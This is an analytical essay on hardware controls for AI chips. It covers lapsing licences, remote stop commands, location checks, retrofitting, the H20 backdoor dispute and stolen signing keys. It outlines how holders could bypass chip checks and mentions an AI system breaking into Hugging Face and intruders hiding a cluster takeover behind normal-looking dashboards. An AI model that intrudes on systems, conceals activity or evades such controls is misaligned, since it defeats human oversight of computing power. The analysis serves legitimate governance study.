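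An authority that lost its key and had no spare would have to ask the chip maker for new firmware, and chips with the public key wired into their silicon could never receive another licence. To protect honest owners from this, designers could let a chip run freely after, say, a year without a valid message. But a disconnected chip cannot distinguish an authority that has lost its key from one that is refusing to renew a licence, so a smuggler could store 2,000 accelerators for a year and then use them without restriction.

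The authority could instead sign a release message in advance and divide it among a separate group of trustees, who would publish it only if the authority could no longer sign. Honest owners could then release their chips, but a smuggler could not do so just by waiting. The trustees would have to guard the message as carefully as the signing key, because anyone who assembled it could permanently release every chip that accepted it.

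## Whether an authority could regain control of deployed chips

An authority whose own keys are safe still has to affect chips that somebody else holds. The argument that it could do so needs six premises:

1. The chip, or the server around it, accepts a key that the authority holds or can compel someone to use.
2. A command can reach the chip, or a permission stored on it will lapse.
3. The chip fails closed.
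4. The holder cannot remove or bypass the check.
5. The holder has no adequate substitute for the chips.
6. The authority acts in time.

If all six premises are true, the authority can stop the holder's work, but it can't recover the hardware or undo a finished training run. If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 53% chance that all six were true. In practice, the premises tend to fail together, because someone who hides chips will probably also disconnect them and look for a way around any check.

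### Command and lapse

A command takes effect when a message arrives, such as an instruction to a management controller to cut the power or new firmware for a GPU to load. A lapse, such as the expiry of an operating licence, takes effect when no renewal arrives.

The holder's simplest defence against a command is to unplug the network cable, but this does not stop licences from lapsing. Short of sending someone to the building, lapse is the only method that works on isolated hardware. Suppose thieves take 2,000 of the 10,000 accelerators and run them in a building with no outside connection. If the authority sent an order to stop on 1 March, it would reach none of them. But if each chip held at most 30 days of licences and the authority stopped issuing more on 1 March, every chip would have stopped by 31 March. The thieves could carry licence files into the building by hand, but the chips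 would accept only files that the authority had signed.

An authority can disable missing chips by letting their licences lapse only if the licence check was installed before the chips disappeared. This method is also slower than a shutdown command and harder to target at particular chips. An administrator can switch a single server off and back on within minutes, but a licence remains valid until its allowance is used up.

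The authority also has to know which licence applicants to refuse. As Petrie points out, someone with smuggled chips would have to lie to get a licence, and a convincing shell company might succeed for a while. Supply chain insiders could make the lie more plausible. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). But the smuggler would have to repeat the lie at every renewal, and a single surprise inspection could expose it.

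### Testing the premises on today's chips

#### Keys and legal power

NVIDIA's GPUs accept firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the US government can give NVIDIA orders, so the authority has some means of controlling the chips. But for a cluster in Kuala Lumpur, the cloud company holds the credentials that could be used to stop the machines. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of overseas computing power to Chinese firms, The Standard reports. According to CBS News, NVIDIA supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the department's existing rules on remote access, which suggests that their present legal basis is open to challenge. These measures restrict whom the cloud company may serve, but they don't give American officials the credentials to stop its machines.

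#### Failing closed

Today's accelerators keep working when a remote check fails because a certificate is revoked or expired or a monitoring agent is missing. The Chip Security Act would not change this, since, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, it does not require a kill switch.

A chip can also fail partly closed. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. An honest owner could still use the GPU to diagnose the fault, but 10,000 of these GPUs would do only the work of 100.

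#### Substitutes

Stopping a chip achieves little if its holder can do the same work elsewhere. According to Infobae, NVIDIA has called the known diversion of its products to China "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. If so, stopping every smuggled chip would hardly slow Chinese AI development. But Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, which would be hard to replace quickly.

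Experts also disagree about how soon China could make its own replacements. Ansari cites one assessment that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away" and another that some recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs. A chip holder could also spread the work over many small clusters. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

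#### Time

US enforcement has been slow compared with how quickly a large cluster can train a model. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that the case, by then led by the Justice Department, was still open in November 2026. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators could reach the proposed training ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than 12 days.

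One reason for the delay is that the bureau responsible for export controls has few staff and little money. Transformer reports that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs. The chipmaker may not report smuggling either. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Representative Gregory Meeks's account of a closed session on 1 December 2026, Huang acknowledged under oath that some American AI chips had reached China, though he did not specifically say that they were NVIDIA's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

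Licences would help an authority that is slow to act, because the chips would stop working unless it signed a new licence. Officials with doubts about a company could decline to sign while they investigated. However, honest companies under suspicion could lose the use of their chips before anyone had proved anything.

### Four clusters compared

The table applies the premises to four clusters under present practice. The last row adds chips that check their own licences, as researchers have proposed.

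| | Cooperating US cloud | Overseas cluster in Kuala Lumpur | Smuggled chips in a hostile state | Cluster with hijacked administrator credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Operator's credentials, by legal order | Cloud company's credentials, if it agrees or its government compels it | Only NVIDIA's firmware key | Operator's own credentials may no longer work |
| Command or lapse | Command, through the staff | Command, if the company passes it on | Neither | Remote command may fail, but staff can cut the power |
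| Fails closed | Unnecessary, since staff switch it off | No | No | Only when the power is off |
| Bypass | Possible, but the operator does not try | The company can remove the monitoring agent and decline new firmware | Nothing to bypass | The intruder can block commands but cannot guard the circuit breakers |
| Substitutes | Other clouds, mostly under the same law | Few, if the company depends on NVIDIA | Chinese chips, older chips, rented clusters | Other machines, if the intruder has copied the model |
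| Time | Hours | Days to months | Usually too late | Minutes to days, depending on when somebody notices |
| Can the authority stop it today? | Yes | Only with local cooperation | No | Probably, from inside the building |
| With chip licences | Yes, but they add little | Yes, after the remaining licences run out | Probably against smugglers, doubtful against a state laboratory | Yes, if somebody stops the renewals |

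Domestically, a government order is enough, as when Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June 2026. Licences make the most difference overseas. The cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could ignore an American order today, but with licensed chips it could do so only until its licences ran out.

The cluster with hijacked credentials differs from the others because its physical holder is on the authority's side. The intruder might be a criminal, a foreign agency or an AI system like the one that broke into Hugging Face. It could lock out the administrators and keep jobs running, but someone in the building can still cut the power at a circuit breaker. The staff must first notice the intrusion, which may take days if the intruder keeps the dashboards looking normal.

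Licences would be a weaker backup here than they seem. Operators would normally automate renewal, so after a takeover the same software would keep requesting licences, and the authority would keep signing them until somebody warned it. With six-month licences, even an immediate warning could leave the intruder with months of computing. Shorter licences would reduce that time but cause more shutdowns when the renewal service failed. Neither licences nor a circuit breaker on this cluster would stop a copy of the model already running somewhere else.

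### Retrofitting

Millions of accelerators are already in use without a licence check. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update might bring licensing to existing chips within a year. Even if Petrie is right, owners would have to install the update, and they gain nothing from firmware that can disable chips they can now use freely.

#### Reasons to accept the update

The most direct approach is a law requiring owners to install the firmware, which would work in countries willing to pass one. For other countries, Petrie suggests offering easier approval of future chip purchases to owners who install the update. This could work well on growing cloud companies. NVIDIA is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas neoclouds, so it evidently expects such customers to accept significant conditions. However, licensing firmware is a larger demand because, unlike Fleet Intelligence,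 it can stop a chip from working.

Petrie suggests that chipmakers might also adopt licensing if governments then let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. That incentive looks weak at present. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

An authority would also need proof that owners had installed the update and kept it. A company could load the licensing firmware, show it to an inspector and then go back to the old version. Rollback protection prevents this only after the owner has set it to block the old version, so Petrie proposes that the chip include this setting in a signed report. If current reports do not include it, the chipmaker would have to add it.

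#### Drivers, support and repairs

NVIDIA could withhold new drivers from anyone who declined the firmware. An owner who kept the old driver and firmware could continue the same work, but would gradually lose security fixes and compatibility with new AI software. That loss might be serious within a year for a commercial cloud whose customers expect the latest tools, but someone training models in secret can keep using the same working software indefinitely.

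Petrie also suggests making the update a condition of the warranty. Refusing repairs would work slowly. If 5% of working accelerators failed each year and the holder could not fix any of them, about 8,570 out of 10,000 would still work after three years. The holder could also use broken servers for spare parts. Smuggled chips probably have no usable warranty.

A manufacturer has more power over machines that need its engineers for maintenance. The Match Act, another of the measures cleared for the defence bill, covers the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Eastland reports that an earlier text would have stopped firms such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing certain machines already in customers' factories, while the current text requires US permission for each restricted tool. NVIDIA has less of this power over its GPUs, which can run in servers for years without a visit from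 the company.

#### Waiting for old chips to matter less

An authority could leave existing chips alone and put licence checks only in new ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a licence check, the older chips would provide about 44% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 4% after four.

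A cluster of 10,000 old, unlicensed accelerators could still perform the same 10<sup>25</sup> operations four years from now, and better training methods would probably produce a more capable model from them. Retrofitting is therefore most useful for chips now in lawful hands that somebody may later steal or resell. If the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur had installed the firmware before the theft, the 2,000 missing accelerators would stop working. Retrofitting would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken into China.

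### What engineers can build, and when

Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those in the research stage are plausible but have no working prototype. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
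| Deployable now | Refusal of service by cloud companies, export controls, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Location checks by signal delay, registers of chips |
| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

The mechanisms that work now depend on a cooperative company or an on-site inspection. Ansari classes those that could stop a chip held by an uncooperative party as still needing research. Foster's planned 2027 bill would require one of these, licensing. When Foster first described his ideas in 2025, independent experts told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available, but Reuters did not report that they agreed about licensing. Ansari advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that assume it will succeed.

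This seems to contradict Petrie's estimate of a year partly because the two set different standards. A firmware check might be ready soon but still be too weak for an authority to rely on against a capable attacker. Ansari also chose the more cautious rating where published sources disagreed about readiness.

#### Three classes of adversary

Ansari argues that designers should stop asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof" and ask who would be attacking it.

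- **Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules** would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot, which chips such as the H100 already have in some form, can in principle handle this.
- **Well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them** could use equipment on open sale. They might measure a chip's power use to work out its secrets, or disturb its voltage so that it skips a check.
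- **States with semiconductor laboratories** could open a chip and edit its circuits. Doing so to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, so Ansari worries more about a state that plants a backdoor in the design or at the factory.

Petrie's off-switch design budgets 40,000 transistors for each security block. Judging by experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari considers this tight once designers add protection against power measurements and voltage attacks. Larger blocks would take up more of the chip. No one has manufactured either Petrie's design or a flexHEG and tested it against physical attacks.

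Reusing the counters that already measure work inside an H100 would cost less than adding new circuits. But NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against an attacker. The counters might still work for domestic rules that cover cooperative cloud companies.

#### The closing window

Ansari's schedule comes from CNAS, which allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

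By then, governments may be unable to impose rules on chip design. Such rules work only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and friendly governments can regulate those companies. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this advantage fades by about 2032, and in the optimistic one, by about 2036. Even the fastest schedule would finish just as the advantage faded in the pessimistic scenario, and the slowest would finish about a year before it faded in the optimistic one.

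These dates are rough because the readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts, and secret projects at companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Whatever the exact dates, a government that wants licensed chips in the 2030s has to start developing them several years earlier.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters of hardware controls aim to deter evasion, even if some people could still defeat the controls. Ansari's standard for companies and non-state groups is that cheating should cost more than obeying. Belfield (2025) likewise argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that controls on chips could discourage diversion and keep diverted chips out of large clusters. Smugglers work for profit, so they will give up if the chips are no longer worth the effort.

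How well this works depends on whether an attacker pays once or for every chip. Suppose a smuggler gains $30,000 from each working accelerator. One kind of attack exploits a software flaw that costs $5 million to find and almost nothing to use afterwards. Another requires a technician to alter each chip by hand, at $40,000 per chip.

| Chips | Cost per chip of the software flaw | Cost per chip of the physical attack | Total cost of the physical attack |
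|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| 2,000 | $2,500 | $40,000 | $80 million |
| 10,000 | $500 | $40,000 | $400 million |

The controls deter only small smugglers if a software flaw exists, but smuggling is unprofitable at any scale if a physical attack is the only way to bypass them. Even then, a state might still pay $400 million for a cluster it could not get otherwise, since that is well within the $1 billion that Petrie assumes for a secret project.

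Sceptics focus on these buyers. Nathan Brookwood, a chip industry analyst, told Dark Reading (*What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like*, 2024) that "bad guys" would pursue the technology anyway, so constraints on everyone else would be ineffective. He also doubted that chipmakers competing on speed would accept features that might slow their products. Ansari cites a mathematical model that supports a milder version of this worry. In it, very strict export controls can backfire by pushing a rival country to develop its own chips faster.

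Brookwood's argument goes too far if it means that a control is useless unless it stops everyone. Most known smuggling runs through shell companies and resellers, who are sensitive to cost. His objection is much stronger for an emergency halt, because a single determined holder who evades it may be the one the authority needed to stop.

The supporters disagree about how much security a treaty would require. Ansari would accept chips that a state could break into, as long as the break-in left evidence that inspectors could find. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets a higher standard. It requires that the devices resist tampering even by states and that outsiders be able to examine the whole design. Evidence of tampering may be enough between treaty partners who admit each other's inspectors, but it has little value for chips smuggled into a hostile state, because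 no inspector will ever see them.

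## Whether remote controls make chips less secure

A remote control meant for smuggled chips would also be present in chips in military data centres, because both come off the same production line. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US group that also campaigns against backdoors in encryption, opposes the Chip Security Act for this reason. It warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the location check could learn where American and allied governments keep their chips. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker could shut them down. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* similarly calls backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

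Supporters of the bill reply that a location check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Whether they are right depends partly on how those terms are defined.

### Backdoors and kill switches

A backdoor is a way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. People disagree about whether it has to be secret. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, a Reuters report, defines it as a hidden method of bypassing normal authentication or security controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also includes secrecy in its definition, so a published mechanism could never be a backdoor. Yet the group says the Clipper chip had a "built-in government backdoor", although the US government announced the chip openly and said who would hold the keys. The wider definition, without secrecy, fits that usage better and is more useful for judging risk, because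 a thief can do the same damage with a stolen key whether or not the public knew it existed.

A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the holder stop a device. NVIDIA's statement describes a narrower kind, a built-in control that can disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". That wording would exclude an operating licence that the buyer agreed to in the sales contract, even though the buyer's chips would still stop if the issuer refused to renew the licence.

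The table applies the definitions to four mechanisms. The firmware update is the ordinary kind, which the maker signs and the owner chooses to install. The secret access key opens a chip's protected functions, and the maker has kept it to itself.

| Mechanism | Backdoor, if it must be secret | Backdoor, if it need not be secret | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed location check | No | No | No |
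| Expiring licence | No | No | Yes, if the issuer can refuse renewal |
| Signed firmware update | No | No | Only if the maker can force its installation |
| Secret access key | Yes | Yes | Only if it gives the power to stop the chip |

The location check passes easily, though adding geofencing would turn it into a kill switch.

The licence gives nobody a way into the chip, so it isn't a backdoor under either definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says licensing could "effectively create a backdoor", but the harm it describes is attackers making chips useless, which is what a kill switch does.

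Firmware updates are hard to classify because they pass the chip's own signature check, and so bypass nothing, but could contain a backdoor. Someone with the maker's signing key could therefore do more harm than someone with a secret key that only reads a chip's temperature, even though only the second key counts as a backdoor. The definitions help to settle whether a company is telling the truth about its products, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a mechanism is.

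NVIDIA distinguishes between hardware that the user cannot control and optional software that the user can. It considers features such as "find my phone" acceptable because they are the second kind. The Action Fund cites this distinction against NVIDIA, since a software location check would also be acceptable under it. Fleet Intelligence also qualified as optional software until NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it.

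The two sides also cite different parts of the Chip Security Act. The Action Fund relies on a clause that says the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points to the bill's study of stronger mechanisms, which could still recommend a kill switch.

### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a Hopper chip cut down to meet US export rules. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 in April. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the government had lifted the block only about two weeks before the summons, and that NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

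TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which gave two grounds for the summons: that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature". The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told NVIDIA to submit documents.

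The claim about lawmakers was true, but it concerned a bill that had not passed. The claim about the experts would have been serious if the regulator had supported it, but the statement did not name the experts, describe a flaw or mention any test of an H20. According to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), there was no known confirmation that the technology existed.

The regulator may have mistaken American proposals for descriptions of real products, or chosen to treat them that way. Representative Foster and CNAS were both talking about what somebody could build. Foster had said in May that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. CNAS had written in 2024 that current chips already had some of the parts needed for licensing.

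An NVIDIA spokesperson immediately denied the accusation, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". NVIDIA published a longer statement within days, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Its author, chief security officer David Reber, argued that security should rest on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness could shut down a system. He recommended independent validation, but the statement did not include an audit, firmware source code or test results that an outsider could check.

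Chinese state media were not satisfied, and People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs". On 10 August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster claimed that a hardware backdoor in NVIDIA's chips could allow "remote shutdown". It also called the H20 neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and said consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

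#### How a hidden shutdown could work

Commenters on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), raised practical difficulties with remote shutdown. A GPU does not normally handle the server's network connection itself, so a shutdown command might never reach it. A chip could instead need regular messages to keep working, but its owner would soon notice that it failed without them.

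China could test for that second design by running H20s in an isolated building for a few months, although the test would miss a licence that lasted longer. A dormant function that reacts to one particular input would be much harder to find, since the testers would have to guess the input or discover the circuit. A Chinese laboratory could take chips apart to look for one, but finding nothing would not prove that it was absent. NVIDIA likewise could publish evidence against a backdoor but could hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained none.

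The public evidence doesn't support the accusation, but it doesn't firmly rule it out either. The regulator gave no details, and the company that denied the accusation had billions of dollars of sales at stake. But the burden of proof should fall on the regulator, because it had the chips and claimed to know of a specific capability.

#### What happened afterwards

Attempts to sell NVIDIA chips in China continued after the dispute. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Eastland reports that the company still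 earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

By then China's official argument was about trade. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Many other things affect NVIDIA's sales, so it is hard to say how much the backdoor accusation cost the company.

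### The security objection

NVIDIA and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both make roughly this argument against remote controls:

1. A remote control depends on a powerful key or online service.
2. Sooner or later somebody will steal it, misuse it or force its owner to use it.
3. A single failure will then affect a very large number of chips.
4. Foreign buyers will expect this and buy from someone else.

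If all of this is right, remote controls would endanger honest owners' systems and drive customers to suppliers the United States cannot regulate. How much of it is right varies greatly between mechanisms.

#### The added risk

Chipmakers already hold keys that would be dangerous if stolen, such as the key NVIDIA uses to sign its firmware. Anyone who accepts that risk should judge a remote control by how much risk it adds.

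By this measure, a location check adds little risk, because it can use the chip's existing identity key and, as the Action Fund points out, the same channels as remote attestation. Someone who broke into the server could record false results but could not use it to change or stop a chip.

The argument is weaker for a control that can stop chips. A careful owner can refuse to install malicious firmware, even if NVIDIA has signed it, but cannot prevent an operating licence from expiring.

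Some invented figures show the difference for the 10,000 accelerators in the example. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the firmware key, and a 20% chance that the thief then gets harmful firmware onto most of the chips. The yearly chance of a mass shutdown is:

1% × 20% = 0.2%

Now the chips also need licences, and there is a separate 1% chance each year that an attack or accident keeps the licensing service out of action for longer than the chips' remaining licences. The chance of a mass shutdown by either route is:

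1 − (0.998 × 0.99) = 1.2%

Licences add one percentage point to the chance of a shutdown, making it six times as likely. Supporters could accurately cite the first figure and opponents the second. Longer licences would reduce the added risk, but it would take longer to cut off missing chips.

Whether a stolen key endangers honest owners depends on what the key signs, which people who raise this objection also tend to overlook. A stolen licence-signing key mainly hurts the authority, because its missing chips start working again. Honest owners are at greater risk if the key or the service is lost. A stolen key that signs stop commands endangers honest owners directly, because the thief could use it against every chip that the commands could reach.

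Some controls would need no such key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a proposal from RAND to limit which other chips a chip can communicate with. If the maker set that limit permanently at the factory, there would be no key to steal afterwards. But nobody could loosen the limit for an honest customer who wanted to build a larger cluster, or tighten it for one who turned out to be dishonest.

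#### Stolen keys and ordered misuse

NVIDIA has already lost signing keys. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and later published some of what it had stolen, including the private keys for two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, along with the certificates themselves. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions for old drivers. Within days, security researchers found malware signed with the stolen certificates.

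The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining it had added to some of its chips the year before. The limit gave the attackers a demand that some of NVIDIA's customers would support, though as far as anyone knows it did not cause the break-in. If every AI chip had a licence check, its removal would be a more valuable demand for extortionists.

The stolen certificates were for software on the host computer, not GPU firmware. Nobody has reported that Lapsus$ obtained the firmware keys or that any GPU accepted forged firmware. The case shows that a chipmaker can lose keys it should have protected, but it doesn't establish that a chipmaker will lose its most closely guarded keys.

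In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a signing key stolen from the company to forge login tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already signed in. They broke into the email of 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have opened government mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion about a month after it began. When the board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

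An authority with a licensing key would be tempted in the same way to put off replacing it, because each replacement could go wrong and stop honest customers' chips from working, while the danger of keeping an old key is invisible until someone misuses it.

The break-ins at American telephone companies in 2024 are a closer parallel to government control, because they involved a capability that the law required. Since 1994, US telephone companies have had to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. In a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, hackers linked to China got into at least nine telecoms companies. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. They seem to have entered through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the tapping systems probably did not let them in, but those systems did contain valuable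 information.

Location checks, like wiretaps, only read data. The Action Fund is right that a read-only check cannot stop a chip, but spies can still do serious harm with the data it records. A foreign agency could use a list of exported chips' locations to choose targets, and a smuggler could use it to learn whether investigators had noticed a theft. The Action Fund estimates that signal-delay checks are accurate to about 50 miles, which is too coarse to identify a building. Customers' addresses would reveal more, and NVIDIA and the Commerce Department must already have many of them.

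If a read-only check runs in a program with deep access to the server, a bad update to that program could crash the machine, as CrowdStrike's did. An attacker who controlled the updates could do worse. Supporters can fairly claim that the check itself has no power to stop a chip, but they also need to show that the program running it has no such power.

Keys can also cause harm without being stolen, because a government can order a company to use its key and the company may have no lawful way to refuse. This is one form of the concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues warned about. The Action Fund replies that under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit what officials see, unless a later law or court order gave them access to more.

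The H20's history shows why a foreign buyer might worry about remote controls. The US government blocked sales of the chip to China and allowed them again about three months later, but these decisions affected only future shipments. If the chips had needed licences from an American authority to keep running, the same policy change could have stopped chips that Chinese customers had already bought and installed. Splitting the power to sign licences among several countries would reduce this risk, but the US government would have to agree to it first.

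#### How far one failure spreads

A remote control can only affect chips that contain it, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law overstates the risk when it fears that attackers could make "all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". NVIDIA similarly mentions medical scanners, air traffic systems, self-driving cars and casino machines in its statement, but few of these would need the kind of accelerator that trains large AI models.

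Limiting controls to data-centre chips would keep most home and small-office computers out of danger, but only if the law excluded other chips. heise online found the 2025 bill broad enough to cover the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. A location check on a gaming card might do little harm, but if Congress later applied a licensing rule to the same list of products, a failure could affect computers in homes and small offices.

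Designers can also give each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie recommends. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. With one key for all 10,000 accelerators, the average number affected is:

1% × 10,000 = 100 chips a year

With ten keys for 1,000 chips each, the average loss is still 100 chips. The chance that at least one key fails rises to about 9.6%, so small failures become more common, but the chance of losing all ten at once is negligible if the failures are independent. Dividing the keys greatly helps a government that worries about losing a whole country's computing power at once, but it doesn't help an owner of ten chips.

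The Microsoft case shows how such a division can fail. The company kept separate keys for consumers and organisations, but the separation depended on software that failed to check which kind of key was being used. Ten keys give little protection if a chip can accept one in place of another, or if all ten are in the same building. Requiring several signatures protects against the theft of one holder's share, but it also doesn't help if the chip accepts a signature it should have rejected.

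Shared signing also works better for rare orders to stop a cluster than for routine licences, which computers would have to sign automatically. An attacker who took over those computers could sign licences without any official's approval.

Flaws in remote controls are harder to contain when old chips remain in use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that these chips could keep a flawed mechanism after manufacturers had fixed it in newer models, which would add to the work of security teams that already struggle with unsupported products. A careful rule would give every control an end date or a safe way to remove it.

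#### What foreign buyers would do

The H20 dispute shows that suspicion alone can put sales at risk. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the chip without publishing evidence that it had a kill switch. If American law required one, NVIDIA could no longer deny that its chips had it and would have to persuade customers that the right people controlled it.

But China is an unusual customer, because it is in open competition with the United States over AI and has its own chipmakers to support. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that since November 2026, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A cloud company in Malaysia may therefore be unable to get NVIDIA chips unless it accepts monitoring.

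The Action Fund expected monitoring to help exports because, if Washington cannot tell where chips go, it will block sales to whole regions, and buyers there will turn to China anyway. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia, partly supports this. He told Martin that the new rules were slowing business with honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get orders approved.

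One reseller's opinion is weak evidence, and he was talking about a monitoring tool that can't disable chips. A buyer who accepts monitoring might still refuse a chip that an American official could disable. Governments, armies and hospitals would be the most reluctant, because they could not tolerate a sudden shutdown.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that security mechanisms could make chips slower or use more power. A timing check in software should have little effect on speed or power use, and Petrie's off-switches would take up only a small part of each chip. Neither drawback seems large enough to drive away many customers by itself, and they probably care more about who holds the keys.

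### What each mechanism would add

The objection that remote controls make chips less secure is strongest against a power to stop chips that is permanent, secret or usable by one party alone. It is weakest against a disclosed location check. The table compares the mechanisms with signed firmware, which AI chips already use.

| Mechanism | New asset to protect | Worst misuse | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
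| Signed firmware, as today | None, since the maker already has the signing key | Harmful firmware on every chip whose owner installs it | Offline signing key, and owners who update in stages |
| Location check by signal delay | Landmark servers and the record of locations | Spies find sensitive clusters, or honest chips appear to have moved | Keep few records, and investigate a failed check before acting on it |
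| Monitoring agent | The agent's update channel and the maker's cloud service | A malicious program on every enrolled server | Published source code, and customers who install only matching versions |
| Short-lived certificates | The renewal service and its signing key | Verifiers reject honest owners' chips | Early renewal and a standby service |
| Operating licence in firmware | The licence-signing key and service | Honest owners' chips stop as their allowances run out | Licences that outlast likely outages, and replacement firmware |
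| Operating licence in silicon | The same, with public keys that nobody can replace | Chips stop permanently if every copy of the signing key is lost | Separate keys for each batch, with backups in several places |
| Remote stop command | The key that signs the command | A thief stops every chip that the command can reach | Several signers, and stops that end automatically |
| Administrator account for an authority | The account's password and other credentials | An intruder erases disks or damages firmware across a cluster | An account that can only cut power, with a second person's approval |
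| Escrow of owners' keys | The stored copies | An intruder signs firmware in the owner's name | A separate key for the authority, with limited functions |
| Treaty rules changed by signed updates | Each country's share of the signing key | A group of signers imposes a hostile rule on every chip | Higher thresholds for permanent changes, and separate review by each country |
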